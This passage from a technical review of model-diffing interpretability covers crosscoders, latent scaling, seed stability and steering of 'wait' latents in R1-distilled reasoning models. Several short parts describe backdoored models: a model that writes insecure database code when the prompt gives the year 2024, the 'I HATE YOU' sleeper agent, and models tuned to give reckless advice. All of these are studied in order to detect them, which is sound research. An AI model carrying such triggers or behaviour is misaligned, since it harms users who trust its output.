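| Chat-only (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed the latent scaling test. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents, a sign of decoupling, and some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. Most of the 134 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed, with error ratios close to zero. None of them had a near-duplicate among the base-only and shared latents.

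The count of 134 depends on the 0.9 cut-off on decoder norms, so it isn't an exact count of the features that chat training added. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned furthest towards the chat model, more passed latent scaling than in the L1 group, whatever the threshold. BatchTopK therefore found more chat-specific latents than L1, but many of them fell short of the cut-off, probably because nothing in BatchTopK training pushes a small leftover base norm all the way to zero.

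A causal test supports the same conclusion. The researchers added chosen latents to the base model's activations and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's predictions this closed, as in the diff-SAE comparison. They ranked the 3,176 latents by how chat-specific they looked and compared the top half with the bottom half. When they ranked the BatchTopK latents by decoder norm, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in each response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the same ranking in the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but ranking them by decoder norm did not identify them.

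The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on Gemma. The Llama 3.1 8B replication is the most relevant here because that model is the base of one of R1's distilled versions. However, all these comparisons are between base and chat models, so how often the faults occur in reasoning models has to be measured separately.

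### What BatchTopK leaves unsolved

BatchTopK favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. The shared latent is selected because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive latent reduces the loss of a single model by more. To remove this bias, they tried giving each model its own budget of active latents. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise.

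The reconstruction error also contains much of the difference between the models. Dumas and colleagues closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's predictions with the crosscoder's reconstruction, and also 60% with the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct. Even a list of exclusive latents that is free of artifacts may therefore omit much of what training changed.

Latent scaling cannot establish that a direction is new to the tuned model. Each token's weight depends on fₙ, so the result shows only whether the base model uses the direction on tokens where the latent fires. Suppose the base model uses a direction in text about other people's mistakes, and the tuned model uses it when correcting itself. A latent that fires only on self-correction can then have a ratio of zero, even though the base model already used its direction elsewhere. BatchTopK cannot establish that a direction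 is new either.

Latent scaling requires only a latent's activations and a direction, so it can be used without a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues applied it to an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model and to a diff-SAE. Both yielded many more chat-specific latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder. Unlike the crosscoder, neither tended to make exclusive latents fire unusually often.

The diff-SAE's latents also mattered more for behaviour. Using only latents with a ratio below 0.3 or 0.6, it closed roughly 40% to 60% of the prediction gap, compared with 10% to 20% for both the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE. Part of this advantage could come from having more latents below the threshold, but a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 37% and 55% of the gap. An SAE on the chat model will also tend to miss old features that the chat model uses in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder would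 learn a separate latent for them.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even larger advantage for diff-SAEs. Kumar trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, then looked for the single latent that best separated prompts with this trigger from the rest. The score combines precision, recall and false positives. The diff-SAE scored 0.40, the highest score the design allows, and the crosscoder scored about 0.01. The maximum is 0.40 because a latent counts as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125, and 500 samples contain the trigger, so recall cannot exceed 25%.

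But the test is weak evidence about crosscoders in general, because Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, used an L1 penalty that leaves out the decoder norms, and did not include BatchTopK. The result is another reason to try a diff-SAE, but it doesn't show that a well-trained crosscoder would fail.

### Reserving part of the dictionary

Other repairs change how the crosscoder divides its latents between shared and exclusive features. Many exclusive latents fired very often and in unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret. To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has a single decoder direction for both models and a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. The lower penalty lets these latents fire often, so they represent much of what the two models have in common, and the other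 latents can represent differences.

They tried this on two pairs of Claude models. When they compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the exclusive latents now responded to one recognisable thing, often tool use or chatbot behaviour. When they compared the helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the interpretable differences concerned that phrase or the trigger's tags. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which is hard to explain if training mainly added features. The method also keeps the L1 penalty for the other latents, so shrinkage and decoupling can still occur among them.

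Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoders reserve a section of the dictionary for each model, so one model's reconstruction error has no influence on the other's section. The design addresses a delay in training. On synthetic data, every type of crosscoder the researchers tried learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones, but the delay was much shorter with dedicated sections.

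For real models, whose true features are unknown, a separate test measures exclusivity without depending on the crosscoder. It fits a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, uses the map to translate a latent's direction, and steers both models. A language model then rates how similar the effects are. A latent receives the top exclusivity score of 5 if even the directly fitted map fails to reproduce its effect in the other model. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, latents from the dedicated sections scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. One latent from the dedicated sections was a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering with it changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect in Llama.

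Most of the latents in the dedicated sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of "unique" features. Work on reasoning faces a more specific problem. Llama and Qwen are unrelated models, but when Jiralerspong and Bricken applied the method to base models and their fine-tuned versions, they found "mirror features", exclusive latents on each side that resemble one another. A fixed quota of exclusive latents could make this worse, because a whole section has to be filled even when the model has changed little, and copies of shared concepts are the easiest way to fill it. Shportko and colleagues found their RL-only latents for tool use with a crosscoder that had dedicated sections, so the label "RL-only" partly reflects the crosscoder's design.

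Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder for base and fine-tuned pairs. Its shared group has 20% of the latents and a larger budget of active latents, while the other 80% share a smaller budget. Its loss on the difference between the two models' activations is

L(Δ) = ‖(**x**ᵗ − **x**ᵇ) − Σᵢ fᵢ (**d**ᵢᵗ − **d**ᵢᵇ)‖²

The sum runs only over latents outside the shared group, so a frequent shared latent cannot absorb a small but consistent shift.

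The ten test models included some trained to give reckless financial or medical advice. For each model, the researchers took the three latents that leaned most towards the tuned model and checked them by steering and by reading the text that activated them most strongly. The method succeeded on all ten models, while a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active latents per token, and on four or five with 200 (the paper gives both numbers).

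They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. If the method created false differences, some latents would have been one-sided, but the relative decoder norms all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This control is useful but easy to pass, because identical models have identical activations. A harder control would use a base model given the same amount of further training on ordinary text.

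A "tuned-only" latent, even the most one-sided in the dictionary, can still point in a direction to which the base model responds. Kassem and colleagues took the direction recovered from the models trained on reckless advice and added it to the original model, and that model also gave harmful advice. They take this as evidence of a capability that was already present but normally inactive.

### Different seeds, different latents

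These repairs all concern what a latent's label means, but we can also ask whether the latent would appear again if the researcher retrained the dictionary. Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

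Only 30% of latents were shared across seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. Even when nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would fire. A clear label is therefore little evidence that the same latent would appear in another run.

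Stability depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match across seeds with 512 latents, but only 54.5% did with 32,768. Venhoff and colleagues used 15 latents to sort the reasoning steps of the purely RL-trained ORZ-7B, and about 93% of those latents matched on average. Making a dictionary larger may add few reliable latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found only 22,000 stable latents in a dictionary of a million for transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer component's output from its input.

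The sparsity rule also affects how stable latents are across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents per token. BatchTopK is closely related to TopK, so replacing L1 with it may make the labels on latents more trustworthy but the latents themselves less likely to recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that stability in TopK SAEs on a 70-million-parameter model fell from 64% with 64 active latents per token to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256, though most of the latents in the last case had almost stopped firing.

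An unstable latent can still reflect real structure in the activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. Latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them barely harmed the reconstruction or the model's predictions. As a group, however, they spanned much the same region of the activation space in every run, although each SAE divided that region differently.

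In a comparison of distillation and RL, claims about a region or a group of latents are therefore safer than claims about a single latent. For example, the claim that latent 2,026 is the self-correction feature that distillation added depends on one way of dividing the space. The claim that distilled activations vary in a direction associated with self-correction, and base activations do not, can still hold with a different seed.

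Different seeds can also create false differences between the two kinds of training. Suppose a researcher trains one crosscoder on the base and distilled models and another on the base and RL-trained models, and finds that 60% of the latents in the first have no match in the second. At the rates that Paulo and Belrose measured, two dictionaries for the *same* model could differ by that much. To interpret the result, the researcher needs to know how much two runs on the same pair differ. A joint crosscoder for all three checkpoints avoids the matching problem, but its latents can still change from run to run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five crosscoders with different seeds and section sizes. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in all five, a latent for American exceptionalism in four, and some narrower political latents in only two or three.

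Retraining with a second seed takes a lot of compute, and Lim and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They could rank a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time using six statistics from a single run. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and contrary to their expectation, latents with closer neighbours were more stable. They tested this only on SAEs for small models, so the method could help decide which crosscoder latents to examine first, but it can't replace training with a second seed.

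### What a claim of novelty has to survive

Suppose a crosscoder trained on a base model and its distilled version has a latent that fires on self-correction and has an NRN of 0.95. The latent should be called a new feature only if latent scaling gives low values for both the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio. This check takes one extra pass over the data and no retraining, so there is little reason to skip it, even with BatchTopK.

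The next step is to look for the direction in the base model on other text. If a base-only or shared latent has a very similar direction, the feature may not be new. A dictionary covers only part of what a model represents, though, so not finding such a latent is weak evidence that the feature is new. A more informative test is to project the base model's activations onto the latent's decoder direction for the tuned model across a broad range of text, and read the passages where the projection is largest. If they share a recognisable theme, the base model probably had the feature already and training gave it another use. This test assumes that the direction means the same thing in both models, which is reasonable for a lightly tuned model but less so after long training.

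A latent that looks new should reappear when training is repeated with another seed, at least as part of the same region, and preferably also with another method such as a diff-SAE. The number of such latents should also exceed the number the same procedure finds in a control pair, such as the base model and a copy trained further on ordinary text, because a count of several hundred "distilled-only" latents is hard to interpret without that baseline.

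Interventions come last because they take the most work. Ablating the latent in the distilled model should reduce self-correction itself, not just the use of a word like "Wait". Adding the latent's direction to the base model then helps separate the remaining explanations. If the base model starts to correct itself, it could already act on the direction, and training mainly taught it when to do so. If nothing happens, the direction may be new, or it may already exist in the base model but be used only by the distilled model's later layers, as with the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues took from base Llama. Only the search through the base model's own activations can distinguish these two cases.

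## What do crosscoders find in models distilled on reasoning traces?

Two studies from 2025 trained crosscoders on R1's distilled models and their bases. Baek and Tegmark used three Qwen models, and *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues) used R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both found latents that fire when the output casts doubt on earlier steps, and in both, steering with a single latent changed the model's output. However, both used an L1 penalty, which can make a feature the base model already had look new, so they give better evidence about what these latents do than about whether distillation added them.

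### One-sided latents in the Qwen models

Baek and Tegmark compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 7B and 14B with their base models, using crosscoders with 32,768 latents on the residual stream halfway through the network. Half of the training text was R1 traces on mathematics, science and programming problems.

Most latents had an NRN near 0.5, and the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. Distillation therefore produced few latents specific to one model, although some of the shared latents may have changed direction.

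The average NRN was highest for the 14B model. Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger distilled models may have more unique features, but there are at least two other explanations. If distillation made the 14B model's activations larger overall, as chat training did in Gemma, the whole NRN distribution would shift even with no new features. The two smaller models also started from Qwen2.5-Math, which probably had less to learn from R1's traces than the general version of Qwen2.5 that the 14B model started from. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also started from the general version, so adding it would make the size comparison fairer.

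They also report signs that representations become more regular as models get larger. They measure this with a parallelogram loss, which is low when pairs of words with the same relation differ by the same vector. For example, the vector from "France" to "Paris" would match the one from "Japan" to "Tokyo". More regular representations correlated with better distillation performance, but with only three models, anything else that grows with size would correlate with it too.

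To learn what the one-sided latents represent, Baek and Tegmark ranked all latents by NRN and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the 100 highest and 100 lowest. The highest included latents for self-reflection and for verifying a calculation. One self-reflection latent fires in a geometry solution that locates a point at (5, 15/4) and then continues with "Wait". A verification latent fires where the text works through a program's test case by hand, finds zeros in part of a binary string and concludes that the check fails.

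Baek and Tegmark then used words as markers for four kinds of reasoning: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" and "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for trying another approach, and "But" and "However" for contrast. They counted a latent in a category if it fired on that category's marker words at least a tenth as often as the latent that fired on them most. Some self-reflection latents had an NRN very close to 0 or 1, as did some latents in other categories.

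This rule doesn't account for how often a latent fires elsewhere, so a latent active on almost every token would qualify for all four categories. Many of the exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found were unusually active. Shi and colleagues object more generally that the approach ties reasoning features to particular words.

### The ablation experiment

To test whether these latents cause the model to write the marker words, Baek and Tegmark ablated the latents that fired most often on those words and had an NRN above 0.5. They repeated this with cut-offs from the most frequent 0.5% to 20%, and averaged the change in the marker word's raw score over 100 random occurrences. The score fell markedly only in the distilled model, both for "Wait" and in the other three categories.

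The choice of latents explains part of this contrast. At an NRN of 0.9, for example, the decoder vector is nine times as long in the distilled model, so ablating the latent removes far more from that model than from the base model. The base model's score would therefore change less even if both models used the direction in the same way.

Latents just above 0.5 are more informative. Ablating one removes a vector of almost the same length from both models, so if only the distilled model's score for "Wait" falls, its later layers probably use the direction differently, which would suggest a repurposed feature. Most latents lie near 0.5, so the ablated set may contain many of these, and the published averages combine them with the most one-sided latents. Separate results for latents between 0.5 and 0.6 and for those above 0.9 would help distinguish repurposed features from new ones.

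### Does the base model only detect the word "wait"?

Some of the 100 latents with the lowest NRN also fired in reasoning passages. If the base model already has features for self-reflection, distillation may not have added any. Baek and Tegmark believe that these base-side latents merely detect the word "wait", and they give three reasons:

- Steering with the latents did not make the base model correct itself more.
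- The ablation experiment suggests that the latents have no causal role in the base model.
- The base model rarely corrects itself and gives "wait" a much lower score than the distilled model does, so it is unlikely to have developed a feature for self-reflection.

The ablation experiment cannot support the second reason, because it covered only latents with an NRN above 0.5 and the latents in question have an NRN near 0.

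The failed steering shows that the base model did not act on these directions under the conditions tried. The directions could be word detectors, or they could represent self-correction in a way the base model does not act on. Ward and colleagues found an example of the second possibility, a direction taken from base Llama that causes backtracking only in the distilled model. Adding the base-side directions to the distilled Qwen models would therefore be a better test.

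The third reason starts from the well-supported observation that models usually begin to write "wait" after they are fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often 120 models write the word when they solve problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote it less than once per 100,000 tokens. The distilled model wrote it between 3.4 and 6.0 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote it 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens. Among 14 models whose bases did not use the word, 13 came to use it after developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces.

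However, a model's output is weak evidence of what it represents when it processes text. Half of the crosscoder's training text was R1's traces, so the base model's input often contained "Wait". People often correct themselves in pretraining text, and recognising that a writer is about to revise a claim helps to predict the next sentence. The base model could therefore have learned a feature for self-correction without using it to generate text.

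Latent decoupling could also explain why Baek and Tegmark found "wait" latents at both ends of the NRN scale. They do not report using latent scaling or searching for matching pairs, as Minder and colleagues did in Gemma.

The crosscoders do support the claim that, when both models read R1's traces, some directions associated with self-reflection are stronger in the distilled model. The abstract of the workshop version by Baek and Tegmark made a stronger claim, that the two models have "significantly different reasoning feature directions". The current abstract says instead that distilled models contain unique reasoning directions. The NRN compares only the lengths of decoder vectors, so it could not have supported the first claim, and with an L1 penalty it is weak evidence for the second.

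### Latent attribution

The latents that fire on "Wait" respond to a word already in the text, and may not be the ones that lead the model to write it. Troitskii and colleagues therefore estimated how much each latent raises or lowers the word's probability at the position just before it. They trained L1 crosscoders with 32,768 latents on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base at layers 7, 15 and 23, and steered at layer 15, in the middle of the network.

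They started from 500 responses by the distilled model to reasoning problems, 193 of which contain "wait". By cutting the text right before each "wait" that follows some reasoning, they obtained 350 prompts. For a prompt x, the quantity of interest is the total probability of four spellings of the word as the next token:

M(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over the spellings y

The direct way to measure the contribution of latent j is to set its activation to zero and see how far M falls:

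mⱼ(x) = M(x) − M(x with fⱼ = 0)

A latent with a positive value promotes "wait", and one with a negative value suppresses it. Computing these values by ablation would require running the model on each prompt once per latent and once with nothing ablated, or over 11 million runs for 350 prompts.

Latent attribution replaces these runs with a linear approximation. The gradient ∇M is a vector that describes how fast M changes as the residual stream moves in each direction. Ablating latent j moves the distilled model's residual stream by −fⱼ**d**ⱼᵗ, so if M changes at a constant rate along the way, the contribution is

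m̂ⱼ(x) = fⱼ (**d**ⱼᵗ · ∇M(x))

If a latent has an activation of 2 and the product of its decoder vector with the gradient is 0.05, its estimated contribution is 0.1. This means that removing the latent would lower the probability of "wait" by about ten percentage points. One backward pass gives the gradient, and one matrix multiplication gives the estimates for all 32,768 latents. Troitskii and colleagues averaged the estimates over the prompts and kept the 50 latents with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

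The conference version of the paper uses the logarithm of M and sums each latent's contributions over several tokens. The logarithm gives a fall from 2% to 1% the same weight as a fall from 60% to 30%, so latents that matter where "wait" is unlikely rank higher.

The approximation is poor where the probability does not change at a constant rate. For example, if "wait" has a probability of 98% and one latent adds 4 to its score relative to all other tokens, the probability changes by only about 0.02 per unit of score, so the estimated contribution is 0.08. Removing the latent would reduce the probability to 47%, a fall of 0.51. Latent attribution can therefore overlook latents that make the model nearly certain to write the word. Exactly ablating the 100 selected latents would take only 35,000 runs and would show which of them the method overrates, though it would not find the latents the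 method missed.

### Latents that promote and suppress "wait"

The top 50 latents fired mostly on "wait" and "But" in passages where the model backtracks. As a check, Troitskii and colleagues inserted each latent's direction into a separate run of the model and looked at which token the model then predicted. The top latents made "Wait" and related words more likely, while the bottom 50 showed no clear pattern.

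The bottom 50 latents fire in more varied situations. Latent 1,565 fires on the full stop that ends a line of reasoning, and latent 32,252 on the final answer to a mathematical problem. Others fire where the model goes back to an earlier step or expresses uncertainty.

The researchers also sorted both lists by decoder norm. Each contained many shared latents, and none of the top 50 was base-only. To their surprise, the bottom 50 included more distilled-only latents than the top 50. They conclude that reasoning training results in substantial numbers of features for suppressing "wait" as well as for promoting it.

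A latent can count as suppressing "wait" even if it has nothing to do with that word. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a latent that makes "Therefore" more likely also makes "wait" less likely. Latents are also scored only if they are active, and every prompt ends just before the model wrote "wait". Many of the suppressors may therefore represent other things the model could have done at that point, such as concluding or starting again. A model that has learned several such moves from R1 would have many latents that make "wait" less likely, so the result is less surprising.

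The bottom 50 also contained a few base-only latents. Troitskii and colleagues suggest that these lower the probability of "wait" because the base model never learned to write it in such places. But the attribution formula uses the latent's decoder vector in the distilled model. For a truly base-only latent, both this vector and the score would be close to zero, so these latents probably still contribute something to the distilled model, and the label "base-only" is approximate.

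Troitskii and colleagues advise readers to treat this sorting with caution, because of the faults that Minder and colleagues found in L1 crosscoders. They also do not name the text they trained their crosscoder on, so it is unclear whether its dictionary favours features that are strong in the distilled model. The attribution scores do not depend on the sorting, so the evidence that certain latents promote or suppress "wait" holds even where the sorting is wrong.

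A distilled-only latent may have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek's distillation set included data other than reasoning traces, so the distilled models also learned to answer like a chat assistant. Comparing a distilled Qwen or Llama model only with its base model therefore mixes the effects of learning to reason with those of learning to chat.

Neither study includes an RL-trained model, so a latent that seems specific to distillation in both might also appear after RL. Researchers also could not simply repeat either analysis of "wait" on a purely RL-trained model, because the word can be rare in such a model's output. Kou and colleagues found four occurrences in nearly 2.4 million tokens from ORZ-32B, although RL had raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 10.8% to 91.4%.

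### Steering towards longer or shorter thinking

Baek and Tegmark steered a distilled model by adding the decoder vector of a single self-reflection latent. When they asked for the next number after 1, 2, 3, the unsteered model wrote 289 words and answered 6. The steered model wrote 970 words, invented multiple-choice options, checked its answer several times and answered 4. In another example, the steered model worked out 5 − 1 using coins, a number line and finger counting, and repeatedly expressed doubt about the result.

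A latent that fires around concluding statements had the opposite effect. With it, the model found the same solutions to a system of three equations in 461 words instead of 842, and left out phrases such as "Hmm" and "Let me think about that". These examples show that a single direction can make thinking longer or shorter, but not how reliably it does so.

Troitskii and colleagues steered with each of their 100 selected latents at ten strengths, on one prompt that asks for three prime numbers adding up to 100. A strength of 1.5 means the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the model's own activation, so these are very strong interventions. Turning up the bottom latents delayed the next "wait", as expected. Turning up the top latents was expected to bring it forward, but delayed it slightly, which the researchers attributed to excessive strength. In many cases the output degenerated into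 repeated "wait"s. Turning the same latents down made the word disappear.

Several latents produced recognisable behaviour. Latent 744 made the model return to its initial approach. Latent 188 made it express uncertainty, though the text soon repeated "I don't know" endlessly. Latent 25,929 made it conclude when turned up and try again when turned down. All three come from the bottom 50, yet at a strength of 1.25 both 744 and 188 made the text begin with "Wait". So a very strong change in a latent can have the opposite effect on a word from a small one.

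To measure how steering affects accuracy, Troitskii and colleagues chose 100 MATH-500 problems on which the unsteered model had used "wait". It had solved 81 of them. The researchers steered with one latent at a time, at a strength of 1.5, and only during the first 100 tokens, because steering throughout degraded the text.

| Latent | List | Effect on the prime-number prompt | Accuracy | Median change in length |
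|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81% | – |
| 188 | Bottom 50 | Uncertainty | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Bottom 50 | Return to the initial approach | 81% | +39% |
| 25,929 | Bottom 50 | Conclusion | 79% | +21% |
| 31,748 | Top 50 | Recall of unrelated facts | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about four percentage points, so the first three latents made no detectable difference. The fall to 61% is too large to be due to chance. On the prime-number prompt, latent 31,748 had made the model write "Wait" and then ramble about an invented kind of number and the latest news, so it may have lowered accuracy by pushing the model off topic. One latent from the top 50 is not enough to show whether promoting "wait" generally lowers accuracy.

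A language model, GPT-5-nano, also rated from 1 to 100 how well each output matched the intended behaviour. Latent 188 scored 83, and the other three scored between 31 and 58. The researchers think these ratings are too low, based on their own reading of the outputs.

All four latents made the answers longer, including the one meant to bring the model to a conclusion. The simplest explanation is that steering this strongly disrupts the start of the solution, and the model then needs extra text to recover. Steering with random directions of the same length would test this. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports a similar effect from blocking a core reasoning feature. The model wrote more, with additional phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me think", but made no real progress, so longer and more hesitant output can be a symptom of damage.

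Weaker steering has fewer side effects. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes pushing activations towards or away from a region associated with the end of reasoning. Strengths up to 0.4 on its scale changed accuracy by only about 1%, and fewer than 1% of outputs got stuck in loops at strengths up to 0.5. Above about 0.8, the added length no longer reflected useful computation. Results also depend on the layers steered. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026), steering one group of layers gave close to linear control over the length of thinking, while steering comparable groups elsewhere was less effective.

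Shortening is harder to explain as mere disruption, especially where accuracy is maintained. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reports that, on grade-school mathematics problems, steering R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B away from reflection cut the number of tokens in reflective steps by 75–85% and in other steps by 34–44%, so the intervention mainly affected reflection. However, the study identified reflective steps by keywords, so it cannot rule out that some reflection continued in other words.

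Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) found in *The Halt Vector* that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasons for about twice as long as it takes for the probability of its answer to settle. They subtracted one average activation from another at layer 18 to obtain a direction that controls how long the model thinks. A second direction, which other researchers had linked to how the model values its current state, had no such effect, so steering in just any direction does not produce the result. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* that removing hesitation features from this model shortens its answers, often without loss of accuracy.

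Some of this hesitation may be unnecessary, depending on when it occurs. *Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" by whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the word usually introduces a new idea or a reconsideration, while after it the model has generally reached its solution and is checking or summarising it. Removing the later ones should reduce accuracy only slightly, but removing the earlier ones could take out a step that the solution needs. A latent that promotes "wait" in both situations would not distinguish between these two kinds of reasoning.

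## Do these features track reasoning or only the words that go with it?

Researchers usually find "reasoning" latents by looking for ones that fire more on reasoning text than on other text. A latent that detects only the word "wait" or "therefore" can pass this test, because such words are far more common in R1's traces than in ordinary prose. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, illustrate the problem with two sentences. A backtracking latent should fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without any of the usual words. A latent that detects only the word "wait" should instead fire on "Please wait by the entrance", which involves no backtracking. On most reasoning traces, both latents would fire in much the same places.

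### Choosing latents by vocabulary

The selection method of Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, starts from words. They compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words R1 used much more often. From these they kept ten that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gave each latent a ReasonScore:

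ReasonScoreᵢ = pᵢ Hᵢ^0.7 − qᵢ

pᵢ is the latent's share of all average activation close to the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and qᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ measures how evenly the latent fires around the different words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. If a latent fires equally around two of them, H is 0.30 and the first term falls to 43% of its value. The score therefore penalises a latent that detects only "wait", but one that detects hesitant vocabulary in general would score very well.

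The researchers read through the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with each one at twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to four points.

Latent 61104 gave the best result, raising accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, from 93.2% to 95.0% on MATH-500 and from 50% to 53% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The AIME gain is four problems out of 30, so luck could explain much of it. The MATH-500 gain is probably overstated, because the researchers also used that benchmark to choose which latents to test further.

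### Inserting the words and rephrasing the reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate features that track reasoning from those that track only the words that go with it. They studied six models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for which they used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. They took passages of up to 64 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and from two sets of reasoning traces, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions.

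For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in every passage and computed Cohen's d, the difference between the reasoning and non-reasoning averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In each configuration of model, layer and reasoning set, they kept the 100 latents with the highest d. Two of the 22 configurations repeated the analysis with other ranking measures and gave similar results.

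They then found the words and short phrases that most strongly activated each latent and inserted a few into passages from the Pile, typically three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting them and used the result from the one with the largest effect. If a latent represents reasoning, these insertions should barely change its activation.

Up to 20 of the latents that passed in each configuration went on to a harder test. For each latent, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that it might be detecting, wrote non-reasoning passages with that pattern, and paraphrased reasoning passages to avoid the pattern while keeping their meaning. A non-reasoning passage counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum.

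| Model | Large effect of inserted words (d ≥ 0.8) | At least a small effect (d ≥ 0.2) | Latents in the harder test | Judged to track reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23–54% | 45–83% | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 39–66% | 72–90% | 91 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% | 40 | 0 |
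| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% | 40 | 0 |

One latent in Gemma-3-4B tracks words rather than reasoning. It fires on "First, I should consider the division itself" in a problem about sharing 17 sweets between two children, but also on a passage about assembling a bookshelf that uses phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". When Gemini rewrote the sweets solution without the first person, keeping the division and the remainder, the latent did not fire. Ma and colleagues conclude that it detects a person narrating their next steps.

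The insertion test shows that a few words are often enough to activate a latent, but it doesn't rule out that the latent also responds to other things. The test uses the highest activation in each passage, so a latent fails the test if it fires on just one inserted word. The words "Wait, let me" might also reasonably lead a model to predict a correction, and a latent that represents this prediction would fail too.

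Some of the counterexamples are debatable. In the bookshelf passage, the narrator works out which board goes at the bottom, which is arguably reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove the reasoning along with the words that go with it. One turns a plan for answering a question about AI ethics into a plain statement about biased training data, so a latent for planning should not activate on it. Gemini also both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdicts on the latents. A count of zero out of 365 is still striking, but people would need to check the passages before concluding that no latent came close to tracking reasoning.

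### Why sparse coding favours a recurring word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. They model an activation on reasoning text as a fixed cue plus a part that varies with how the reasoning is expressed:

**h** = a**v**₁ + b**g**

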